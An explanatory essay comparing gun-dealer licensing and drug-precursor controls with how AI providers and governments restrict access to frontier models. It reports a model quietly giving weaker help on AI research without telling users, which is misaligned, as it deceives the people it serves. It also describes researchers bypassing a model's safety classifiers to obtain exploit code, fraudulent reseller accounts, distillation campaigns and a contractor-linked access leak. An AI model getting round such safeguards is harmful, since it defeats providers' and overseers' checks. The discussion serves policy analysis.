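Webster, Bulzacchelli, Zeoli and Vernick (2006) compared the three cities with Cincinnati, Cleveland and St. Louis, which had run no such campaign. The flow of new guns to criminals dropped abruptly in Chicago, by about 46 percent, and the comparison cities saw no drop at that time. In Detroit it fell gradually, which makes the cause harder to identify, and in Gary there was no significant change. Because the stings, lawsuits, prosecutions and news coverage happened at the same time, nobody can say which of them deterred the dealers.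 The study measured the supply of new guns to criminals, which can fall without a fall in shootings.

Many states add their own rules for dealers. A study of US cities, summarised by Medical Xpress (2009), counted a gun as trafficked if, within a year of its sale, police recovered it at a crime scene from someone other than the buyer. Guns sold within the state were less likely to be trafficked where states strictly regulated and inspected dealers. The five cities with the least in-state trafficking were Santa Ana, Camden, Newark, New York and Boston. Four of them had strong dealer oversight, but all five also had state rules on private handgun sales, so dealer oversight alone can't explain their low trafficking.

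Measuring trafficking within a state also makes strict states look better, because their criminals can buy guns elsewhere. Laqueur and colleagues cite ATF figures showing that the share of California's crime guns from other states rose from 15 percent in 2010 to 29 percent in 2021. Irvin, Rhodes, Cheney and Wiebe (2014) avoided this problem by looking at firearm homicides, and found lower rates in states that licensed and inspected dealers. But states that choose strict dealer laws differ from other states in many ways, and the study could adjust for only some of them.

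The local studies are the better evidence because they examine changes that happened on a known date. They suggest that dealers respond quickly when they expect consequences, though the response may fade as the pressure eases.

### The 2021 revocation policy and its repeal

Before 2021, ATF's inspectors sometimes recommended revoking a licence only for their superiors to settle for a warning, as The Trace (2024) found. In June 2021 the Biden administration introduced what became known as the zero-tolerance policy. ATF would now presume revocation if a dealer had wilfully committed any of five violations:

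- selling to someone who may not have a gun
- skipping a required background check
- falsifying records
- ignoring a trace request
- refusing an inspection

According to Just Security, the policy allowed exceptions in extraordinary circumstances, and a dealer could appeal within ATF and then to a federal district court. ProPublica reports that revocations rose from fewer than 50 a year from 2019 through 2021 to 183 in 2024. The 2024 total was still only about 2 percent of the dealers ATF inspected that year.

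Dealers complained that they were losing their businesses over paperwork. One in Indiana told ProPublica that his violations included a mix-up over an Amish customer's name. The Raleigh shop that sold the Middletown pistol also lost its licence, but its violation was selling a gun to an 18-year-old when the state's minimum age was 21. Its owner says he reported that sale himself. Daryl McCormick, a retired ATF agent, worried that resentful dealers would stop tipping off the agency about suspicious buyers.

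ATF should also probably have closed some shops years earlier. Authorities traced more than 1,700 crime guns to Arrowhead Pawn in Georgia between 2006 and 2010, according to The Smoking Gun's *Trump DOJ Ends Policy That Shuttered Dangerous Gun Dealers*. ATF repeatedly cited the shop for violations, but it kept selling guns until the new policy. The Smoking Gun belongs to Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, so it had reason to choose a striking case. It also reports that dealers kept their licences after 41 percent of the inspections that found one of the five violations, which suggests that the policy was less automatic than its name implies.

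The Trump administration repealed it on 7 April 2025, according to ATF's *Enhanced Regulatory Enforcement Policy* (2025). ATF (2025) announced a replacement in May, under which inspectors consider intent, past compliance and whether the dealer reported the problem. ATF's *Protecting Second Amendment Rights* (2025) says that dealers who had lost their licences could reapply. As written, the new policy is reasonable, and it might have spared the owner in Raleigh. The table compares its first months with the year before, and the earlier figures come from ATF's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

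| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence holders | 128,690 | 127,739 |
| Inspectors | 857 | 722 |
| Compliance inspections | 9,696 | 8,472 |
| Inspections leading to a warning conference | 214 | 547 |
| Inspections leading to a surrendered licence or closed business | 1,488 | 881 |
| Inspections leading to a recommendation to revoke | 195 | 83 |

ATF had fewer inspectors in 2025, but each did about as many inspections as before. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would have recommended revocation in about 170 cases instead of 83, so most of the fall in recommendations comes from more lenient decisions. This happened even though the old policy was still in force for the first half of the fiscal year. Warning conferences, in which officials meet the dealer to discuss violations, more than doubled.

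Licence revocations have since fallen sharply. ATF's director, Robert Cekada, said in September 2026 that inspectors had cited dealers for 80,000 violations so far that year and that the agency had revoked 12 licences, compared with 90 the year before (Lickenbrock, 2026, *ATF Leaders Pander to Gun Rights Groups at 2026 Conference*). A recommendation to revoke a licence now goes through several layers of review and takes effect only if Cekada personally approves it. ATF has also given new licences to at least 23 shops that had lost theirs, according to a CNN investigation reported by The Smoking Gun. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the administration was scrapping more than three dozen firearms regulations.

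Most gun dealers rarely see an inspector. In fiscal 2025, ATF inspected 6.6 percent of licence holders, a rate of one visit every 15 years. Nearly 50,000 of the licences belong to collectors, though, and don't allow them to run a gun business. If ATF inspected only the other licence holders, each could expect a visit about every nine years, which is still three times the interval ATF aims for.

Nobody knows what the policy did to crime. Homicides fell after 2021, but they kept falling in 2025 after the repeal. *Just Security* favours the policy but concedes that its contribution is impossible to measure. Trafficked guns can take up to about three years to reach a crime scene, ProPublica notes, so any harm from the repeal might not be visible until 2028.

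### AI providers as licensors

A US company needs no licence to offer a capable AI model to the public. The closest equivalent is in China, where a provider of a public AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a government security assessment and file details of its algorithm before launch. By April 2025, 346 services had filed, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. He notes that companies can plan for these requirements because they are public, although they include political censorship US companies would refuse to carry out.

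In the United States, the providers do most of the licensing. If a security firm in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program wants to serve clients, it needs a separate approval for each service or product, and a named company officer must sign off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

There are two kinds of approval. In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and give the client a finished report. In a constrained product, clients use software built on Claude but can't direct the model themselves, and Anthropic allows this only for defensive work. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme. Gun law has no real equivalent, since a manufacturer can't decide what a dealer's customers do with a pistol. (Resellers who ignore such rules altogether are a problem of diversion.)

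Anthropic also sets conditions for customers who reach Claude through a cloud company. They must link their cloud account before using the programme, and on Google's Agent Platform they must agree to share data with Anthropic. The programme normally requires human review of automatic safety flags, which Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support. For now, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who already have an exemption from its data-retention rule, and these are the Bedrock customers it can monitor least.

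Software can enforce some rules immediately. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its user limit in one of the two higher tiers loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. ATF might take nine years to notice a comparable breach at a gun shop. But software can only enforce rules it can check, such as a user limit, so Anthropic still has to rely on an organisation's own statement that it runs background checks on its staff.

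### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order cited national security but gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

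The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Even a passport check at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem, because many people use Claude through their employer or another company's software, and Anthropic may never learn who they are. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a business could break such an order if its internal tools automatically passed a foreign employee's request to the model. The law firm called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

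According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

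Anthropic argued that the researchers had only reached its safety margin. It sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small error is less likely to let something dangerous through. A bypass may therefore unlock only harmless work. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but its comparison with other models is a strong argument, because blocking Fable would do little to stop an attacker who could get the same code from a model that was still on sale.

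The order was also a poor fit for the problem. If the bypass was dangerous, American criminals could use it as easily as foreign ones, and a ban on foreigners would have left them with access. The ban would also have cut off Project Glasswing's foreign partners. The government presumably targeted nationality because export-control law let it do so quickly.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, including over 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

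By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked ordinary programmers' harmless coding requests more often.

The US lifted its controls on Anthropic's advanced AI models on the condition that the company look for security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This arrangement is close to a conditional licence, although no law had created such a licence and it applied to only one company. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

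### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Hogue-Spears notes that the order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

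Companies may feel pressure to comply with a voluntary scheme after the government has shut down a competitor. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely on 9 July after more testing. A White House official said that OpenAI had not needed permission. OpenAI still waited, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process wasn't "optimal".

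Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards so that officials can test them before a broad release. It will also tell officials about serious bypasses and set aside computing power for government research. It wants binding rules that apply equally to all the leading developers. Such rules would suit a company that has already paid for much of this work, but they would also let the next developer that receives a letter like the one at 5:21 point to a law.

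The government's part in approving customers for Specialized Access is less clear. Anthropic sets no target for how long the joint reviews take. It also doesn't say in its rules whether the officials advise or have a veto, so a rejected applicant may not know whom to persuade.

### Who should decide?

The best case for leaving decisions to providers is that they know their models and can act precisely. Anthropic could change one classifier, while the government's order took down two whole models. A provider can also see how customers behave after approval. Anthropic aims to vet applicants for its lowest tier within days, while an agency that needs 60 days to license a gun shop would struggle to keep up with models that change every few months.

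The customer's position is much weaker than a gun dealer's, though. Anthropic withdraws access for breaches "in our sole discretion". A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but the same company decides. A gun dealer can take ATF to court. One shop near Phoenix did so after four inspections in five years found many violations. It lost, but it got a public explanation from a judge outside the agency, who concluded that it had purposefully disregarded the rules.

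Appeals and exceptions can change many decisions. Under the zero-tolerance policy, dealers kept their licences in 41 percent of cases, including some that ATF excused itself and others that went to a hearing. A provider vetting security firms to short deadlines probably wouldn't make far fewer mistakes, although the task differs from inspecting gun shops. A security-testing firm that is mistakenly refused could lose contracts to a rival with access.

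Anthropic complained that the June order lacked a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its approved customers could fairly ask Anthropic for the same kind of process. ATF also publishes how many applicants it refuses and how many licences it revokes. There are no comparable public figures for Anthropic's and OpenAI's security programmes, so outsiders can't tell whether either company is strict or lenient.

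Providers also have a commercial interest in these decisions. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. It noted that selective access also lets the companies make money from their riskiest models. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, while deciding which other security firms may build products on the same models. There is no evidence that it has refused a firm to protect its own sales. But a wholesaler that let its sales staff decide on suspicious orders had a similar conflict of interest, and the opioid settlement banned that arrangement.

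The clearest warning about competitors came with Fable 5. Anthropic's documentation said the model would detect requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Researchers objected loudly, and one critic argued that concentrating these abilities slowed scientific progress (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and said it would make the limits visible. Willison, a software developer, welcomed this but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

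Anthropic may have had safety reasons for slowing this kind of research, but many people who want help building advanced models are its competitors or might become competitors. A user who gets a refusal can complain or go elsewhere, but one who gets worse answers without being told may waste weeks on them. A public licensing agency would have less reason to hinder these users, because it has no model to sell.

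Public agencies have problems of their own. Annual revocations of gun dealers' licences rose from fewer than 50 to 183 and then fell to a dozen, all under the same statute. Cekada has said that ATF should help keep dealers profitable, which fits poorly with its job of closing bad ones. The June shutdown also shows that a government can act on a weak case, and such a mistake affects every customer at once.

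The DEA decides which firms may trade in precursor chemicals, and suppliers decide whether to fill each order. A similar division might suit AI. A public body could set the conditions for restricted access and hear appeals, while providers continued to vet applicants and watch for misuse. This would slow providers only a little, since applicants would appeal only after a refusal. The public body would need staff who understood the models well enough to overrule a provider, and it would have to compete with providers to hire them.

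## Diversion out of the lawful channel

Closing every corrupt gun shop would not stop most gun trafficking. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* covers 9,708 cases that agents opened between 2017 and 2021. Among the cases where agents could tell how the guns had reached the illegal market, only 1.6 percent involved trafficking by a licensed dealer. Far more involved unlicensed private sellers, people buying for someone else, or thieves.

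Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Better locks stop burglars but not a customer who buys a gun for his cousin, and a stricter background check won't stop that customer if he has a clean record. The table gives examples from each trade.

| What goes wrong | Guns | Drug precursors | AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the good | Burglary of a shop or home | Theft from a warehouse | Theft of a customer's API key |
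| A buyer deceives the seller | False identity document | False identity document | Account in a false name |
| The seller is complicit or careless | Dealer skips the background check | Pharmacy ignores the daily limit | Approved firm lets its clients prompt the model |
| An eligible buyer passes the good on | Straw purchase | Group pools its purchases | Subscriber resells part of a plan |
| The law doesn't cover the transfer | Private sale without a check | Export of finished tablets, which the UN convention exempts | Ordinary account, which needs no identity check by law |

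### Straw purchases, private sales and thefts

A straw buyer has a genuine identity document and passes the background check. The buyer lies about who the gun is for, which no database records. Among the traffickers whose backgrounds ATF knew, 37 percent had no known criminal activity.

Private sales are partly a gap in the law. Everytown's *How do guns enter the illegal market* explains that someone who buys and sells guns for profit without a licence is an unlicensed dealer and is committing a crime. But a trafficker can pose as an owner who sells only occasionally and so needs no licence. Federal law doesn't require private sellers to keep records, so an investigator may have to rely on the seller's memory alone to find out where the gun went next.

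The next table shows how often ATF's agents found each channel. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a case can involve several channels.

| Channel | Share of cases | Average guns per case |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed dealer | 40.7% | 20 |
| Straw purchaser or ring | 39.5% | 11 |
| Theft from a licensed dealer | 17.3% | 14 |
| Theft from a private person | 7.9% | 14 |
| Gun show, flea market or auction | 3.0% | 59 |
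| Corrupt licensed dealer | 1.6% | 57 |

Corrupt dealers are rare in these cases, but they traffic a lot of guns. They accounted for almost 9 percent of cases in ATF's previous study, published in 2000. ATF suggests that better screening of applicants, closer regulation, prosecutions or more careful dealers may explain the decline. It could also reflect which leads agents chose to follow.

A few very large cases raise the averages. More than half of the cases involved five guns or fewer, while 55 of the 7,779 cases with a known number of guns accounted for 59 percent of the guns.

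### Where prisoners got their guns

Another way to study diversion is to ask people who had a gun during a crime where they got it. Alper and Glaze (2019), in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*, analysed a US government survey of 24,848 prisoners. Of those who had a gun during their offence and named a source, 43 percent got it on the street or from the underground market. Another 25 percent got it from a family member or friend, or as a gift, and 6 percent stole it. Only 7 percent bought it in their own name from a licensed dealer, and under 1 percent got it at a gun show.

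These answers fit ATF's findings better than they seem to, because the prisoners described the last transfer, while ATF's agents looked for the point where the gun left the lawful market. If a burglar steals a pistol from a gun shop and sells it to a robber, ATF records a theft but the robber reports a street purchase. A straw buyer's gun may also change hands several times before a crime, so the survey can't show how many of the guns bought on the street were first bought by straw buyers.

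Most of the 7 percent who bought from a dealer in their own name reported that the dealer ran a background check. Many may have been eligible at the time. If so, nothing was diverted, and the check couldn't predict what they would do later.

Guns from friends and relatives are hard to control for a different reason. A law could require a background check for these transfers, but a man who knows why his cousin wants a gun is unlikely to insist on the check.

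The survey relies on what prisoners were willing to admit, and 30 percent of the eligible prisoners in the sample didn't take part. It also leaves out people who used a gun and were never caught, who may have been more careful about where they got it.

### What traces and seizures can measure

A trace can identify a gun's last known retail buyer, but it can't follow the gun through later private sales. Tracing also often fails. Police recovered 96,811 firearms in ATF's trafficking cases, had enough information to trace only 19,674, and identified a buyer for 12,313, or about one in eight of those recovered. ATF attributes much of the shortfall to large seizures of silencers, conversion devices and homemade guns without serial numbers.

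In trafficking cases where ATF could calculate the time from last known sale to recovery, police had recovered 39 percent of the guns within a year and 58 percent within three years. Crime guns that travelled up the East Coast from states such as Georgia and Virginia took longer, with a median of 3.8 years and only 17 percent recovered within a year. ATF treats a quick recovery as a sign of trafficking, so the figures from trafficking cases probably overstate how fast diverted guns move.

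Traced guns are not a random sample of crime guns. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* notes that traces are designed to help police investigate. Of about 2.3 million traces from 2019 to 2023, 9 percent were for guns someone had found, and only 3 percent were for homicides.

No count of investigations or traces can give the total number of trafficked guns. ATF agents documented nearly 230,000 in the cases they opened over five years, or about 46,000 a year. Everytown (2026) estimates that traffickers will have moved 1.27 million guns between 2017 and the end of 2026, or about 127,000 a year. The true number must be higher than ATF's, because agents don't catch every trafficker, but it's very hard to check how much higher.

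Seizures depend on how hard police look. KPBS (2011) reported that police in California weren't finding more methamphetamine laboratories, but two officials thought this might be because fewer police units were searching for them. The national count for 2011 was probably too low, according to GAO's *Domestic Meth Labs* (2013), because police had to report a laboratory only if the DEA paid to clean it up, and the DEA had no cleanup money for much of that year.

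### Groups of buyers under the medicine limit

US federal law limits each person to buying 9 grams of pseudoephedrine a month, in addition to the daily limit. Groups get around both limits by pooling their members' purchases, a practice known as smurfing. Recruited buyers have included students, elderly people and homeless people. GAO's *The Impact of Control Efforts on Meth Labs* (2013) puts the resale price of a box bought for $7 or less at $30 to $100.

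In 2011 an electronic tracking system in 11 states allowed about 15.5 million purchases and blocked about 435,000, just under 3 percent of attempts. That percentage doesn't measure diversion, because some of the blocked customers had probably just lost count of their purchases, and the system couldn't detect a group whose members all stayed under the limit.

Police in Tennessee found one such group in 2012. At least eight people had used more than 70 false identities to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine in nine months, and the tracking system had blocked one purchase. Eight people using their own names could have bought 648 grams in that time under the federal monthly limit, so better identity checks would have made little difference to how much the group could buy.

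Officers told GAO that blocking sales also made suspects harder to identify. Older tracking systems in Tennessee and Indiana recorded purchases over the limit without stopping them, and police could use the offence to get a search warrant. After the states switched to blocking, the computer stopped suspects before they broke the law. An AI provider has a similar choice with a suspicious account. Banning it immediately prevents further misuse, but watching it a little longer might reveal who else is involved.

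A careless seller makes group buying much easier. In 2007 CVS, then the largest US pharmacy chain, introduced an electronic logbook that recorded pseudoephedrine sales but let the same customer buy repeatedly on one day. Groups learned that other large chains didn't allow this, so they went to CVS shops around Los Angeles and sometimes emptied the shelves. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *CVS Admits Illegally Selling Pseudoephedrine to Criminals Who Made Methamphetamine* (2010), the company fixed the problem only after it learned of the government investigation. It agreed to pay $77.6 million, including the $2.6 million it had earned from the illegal sales.

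The two officials who spoke to KPBS guessed that at least half of all pseudoephedrine sold in the United States went into methamphetamine. KPBS called the claim impossible to verify. The guess could be true even if most customers were honest, because a few organised buyers can buy a large share of the tablets. But the officials' work exposed them to the worst cases, so their guess is weak evidence about the whole market.

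### China's transfer stations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but developers there can easily buy it from transfer stations. These are unauthorised resellers that use accounts they control to pass customers' requests to a provider. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (ChinaTalk newsletter, May 2026) describes a market with three layers.

Suppliers at the top of the chain acquire accounts and the means to pay for them. The transfer station in the middle forwards requests, returns the answers and takes payment in Chinese currency. The customers at the bottom include university professors, students, programmers and companies, along with smaller resellers who buy access in bulk. Most participants handle only one or two links in the chain. If Anthropic shuts out one operator, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can start up quickly.

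The services are also illegal in China, because they haven't registered with the government as AI providers, but Qian notes that most small operators go unpunished.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic believes they were using Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

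A later accusation involved a similar number of accounts. ICT Business' *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Gaining Illicit Access to Claude* reports that Anthropic alleged in a letter to the US Congress that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so each account, like each tablet buyer, could look ordinary on its own. Anthropic says it found the earlier campaigns partly by looking for repeated patterns across many accounts.

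These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and the totals include only the accounts it detected. They don't measure the whole market, just as counts of seized laboratories don't measure total methamphetamine production. Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and Qian hints that traffic from China may be part of the reason, though Singapore's wealth and many technology companies could also help explain it.

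Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House, which issued a similar warning in April, misread the market when they present it as a tool of a few Chinese laboratories. She says it exists mostly because many ordinary people want a better coding assistant at a price they can afford. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a laboratory and a student can buy from the same reseller. But if Qian is right about the customers, punishing the laboratories would leave most of the demand in place.

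In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for an identity document and a live selfie. Qian, relying partly on informal conversations, reports that a trade in identities followed, including those of real people in poorer countries. She points to an earlier black market around Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their irises, in which scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. People who sell their identity may later find that someone has used it to open a fraudulent bank account. When a user passes the check with a bought identity, the provider records the wrong person's name, so the check does little to deter the actual user.

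### Why the access is so cheap

Restricted goods usually cost more on the illicit market, as the resale price of cold tablets shows, but access to Claude costs less there. Transfer stations usually charge one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for usage that would cost a dollar at Anthropic's official rates. Qian reports that prices are generally 70 to 90 percent below the official price.

Chinese developers can pay less than Americans do, despite the scarcity, because the resellers often don't pay full price themselves. Some use free trial credits or split one flat-rate subscription among several customers, and some use accounts bought with stolen cards. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found a similar mix of free trials and fraud.

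Customers may also receive a cheaper model than the one they paid for. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited 17 of these services and found widespread substitution. A model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, compared with 84 percent for the official service. Someone who went to a reseller for dangerous technical help might therefore get a much weaker model without realising it.

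The reseller can also make money from its customers' data, because every request and answer passes through its server. Records of programmers working with Claude would be valuable for training another model. Several Chinese developers have claimed that the real profit comes from these records and that cheap access is just a way to attract customers. Qian could not verify how often resellers sell the records.

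So the low price reflects what Anthropic gives away, what thieves steal and what customers reveal about themselves, as well as how badly the country block has failed. Reducing free credits might therefore raise the illicit price more than another identity check would, but honest newcomers would lose their free trials.

The login-software company Okta found English-language services with the same business model. One charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price and said openly that its discounts came from promotional credits. That service and another Okta examined each had fewer than 1,000 users, so they appear tiny compared with the Chinese market.

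### Leaks from restricted tiers

Transfer stations are evidence of leakage around a country block, which is a different problem from leakage out of a vetted tier. The block excludes more than a billion people, and most of those who get around it want the ordinary product for ordinary work. Their demand supports a large industry. A tier for offensive security testing has far fewer accounts and potential users, though an extortionist might pay a lot to get in. The two services Okta examined sold Opus, Sonnet and an OpenAI coding model, and neither listed Mythos.

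The two problems overlap. In February 2026, Anthropic named security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up accounts among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it tightened verification for all three. It didn't say whether any of the fraudulent accounts had reduced safeguards, or whether their owners just wanted cheap access.

The best-known case of unauthorized access to a restricted model happened on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private Discord chat group had gained access to the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company to guess where the model was. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks, but they still had access when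 Bloomberg published its story later that month. The reports describe people using the model on Anthropic's service, not taking a copy of it, despite the word "leaked" in the headline.

Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a contractor's systems and had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

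Stricter vetting of customers would not have prevented this, because the weak point was one of Anthropic's suppliers. It was more like a gun shop's contractor letting friends into the stockroom than a straw purchase. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is a good argument for keeping the list short. He also concluded that China must already have gained access, which is plausible but doesn't follow from one group getting in through a contractor's access.

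Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some more reassuring evidence. Of the operations it describes, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, only one, a distillation case, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. But Anthropic selected these cases from the misuse it had detected, and Fable was publicly available for only about two months of that period.

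No vetted customer of Anthropic's or OpenAI's security programmes appears to have been publicly caught reselling access. But the programmes are young, and this kind of diversion would be hard to detect. If an approved tester runs a few requests for a friend, they look like the tester's own security work in the log.

Resale prices could provide an early warning. Resellers can't get vetted access from a free trial, so they would probably have to charge more than the official price. A large discount would suggest that they had found a plentiful supply.

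### Securing accounts and taking access back

A thief can avoid vetting by stealing the account of someone who has passed it. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A rule like Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys for Defense Access would have cut those three weeks to one at most, unless the thieves could steal the new key too.

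Okta recommends credentials that expire automatically after a short time, because resellers can pool and sell keys that never expire. Willison wants providers to let customers set a strict spending limit on each key. That would at least limit the damage from a stolen key, much as the monthly limit restricts what one person can buy at a pharmacy.

OpenAI has gone further with individual members of its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. Since 1 September 2026 they have had to sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. Anyone who doesn't comply goes back to the standard level of access. The passkey requirement means that a stolen password is no longer enough to get in, and it makes sharing an account with strangers much less convenient. But an approved user can still make the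 AI equivalent of a straw purchase by signing in and typing somebody else's request.

Okta has not seen passkeys in any of the fraudulent sign-up campaigns it tracks. It sells passkey support, so it has an interest in this result. Fraudsters may also have had little reason to use passkeys while most services didn't require them.

Anthropic's limits on the number of users in its two higher tiers address a different risk, that an approved organisation lets in too many people. They don't restrict how much each user can do, so a dishonest firm could still pass on a lot of work through a single account.

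When these precautions fail, a provider can still cut off a stolen or resold account in seconds, even without knowing who is using it. A gun dealer who discovers that a customer was a straw buyer can only call the police, who may take years to find the gun.

Revocation only helps once the provider has noticed the problem, and the Discord group kept using Mythos Preview for some time after first accessing it. Revocation also helps less when the user can easily return. When Anthropic bans a transfer station's account, another replaces it, and Qian reports that resellers can be running again within hours. A small security firm that lost Red Team Access would find it much harder to return under a new name, because a company must usually be at least a year old to qualify.

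## What happened to drug markets after precursor controls

Because of displacement, a control can stop many individual buyers and still leave just as much of a drug on the street. Researchers can't cut off a drug in some towns and not in others, so they study natural experiments, in which a law or police action changed the supply at a known time. The best evidence on precursors comes from a 1995 crackdown on methamphetamine ingredients, limits on cold-medicine sales about ten years later, and the fall in fentanyl deaths in the United States and Canada since 2023.

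### The exemptions in the US laws, 1988 to 2006

The 1988 law did not cover ephedrine and pseudoephedrine tablets, so methamphetamine makers turned to them. Congress passed four more laws over the next 17 years to deal with the products it had left out.

| Year of the law | What it added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Controls on bulk powder | Tablets and other finished products |
| 1993 | Controls on over-the-counter ephedrine products, closer oversight of suppliers | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
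| 1996 | Controls on larger sales of products containing either chemical | Blister packs of any size |
| 2000 | A lower threshold of 9 grams for those sales | Blister packs again |
| 2005, in force from 2006 | Identity checks, logbooks and limits for all retail sales | Methamphetamine made abroad |

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, observed that each federal law before 2005 led makers to switch to a source that was still unregulated. Makers use designer precursors to get around lists of chemicals in a similar way, but in response to these laws they didn't need a new substance and bought the same ingredient in different packaging.

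Congress exempted blister packs, in which each tablet is sealed in its own pocket, because people with colds bought them and a methamphetamine maker would have needed a great many. Enough makers used them anyway that by 2004 states were passing their own limits on cold medicine.

The evidence that the intermediate laws reduced supply is weak. Nonnemaker, Engelen and Shive (2011), in *Are methamphetamine precursor control laws effective tools to fight the methamphetamine epidemic?*, studied the federal law of 2000 and a stricter California law from the same year. They found some signs of lower domestic production, but also evidence that prices fell, purity rose and more people entered treatment, the opposite of what a shortage would cause. Their results varied with the law, the outcome and the comparison group.

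### The two suppliers closed in 1995

The 1993 law had one large effect through its licensing rules, which let the DEA refuse or revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the agency shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine nationwide, according to D'Este (2015), in *Drugs and Crime in the US*.

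Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Other measures fell at the same time:

| Measure | Fall |
|---|---|
| Methamphetamine use among people under arrest | 55% |
| Hospital admissions related to amphetamines | 50% |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | 50% |
| Admissions to drug treatment related to amphetamines | 35% |

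The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests took longer, approaching their earlier levels within eighteen months. Hospitals were still seeing fewer patients in the autumn of 1995, when the price had already recovered, so the price alone understates how long the disruption lasted.

Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. This is surprising because people often assume that methamphetamine users steal to pay for the drug and become violent when they take it. Some users may have stolen more to pay the higher price while others used less and stole less. Or methamphetamine may have caused less of the crime than police believed.

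The study used data from California, as The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* notes, but the whole country lost the same suppliers at once, so there was no unaffected state to compare it with. Anything else that changed in mid-1995 could have influenced the figures. This would be a serious weakness if the changes had been small, but they were large and abrupt. They appeared in prices, laboratory tests of the drug, hospital wards and use among arrested people, as they would in a shortage, and it is hard to think of another event that would cause them all.

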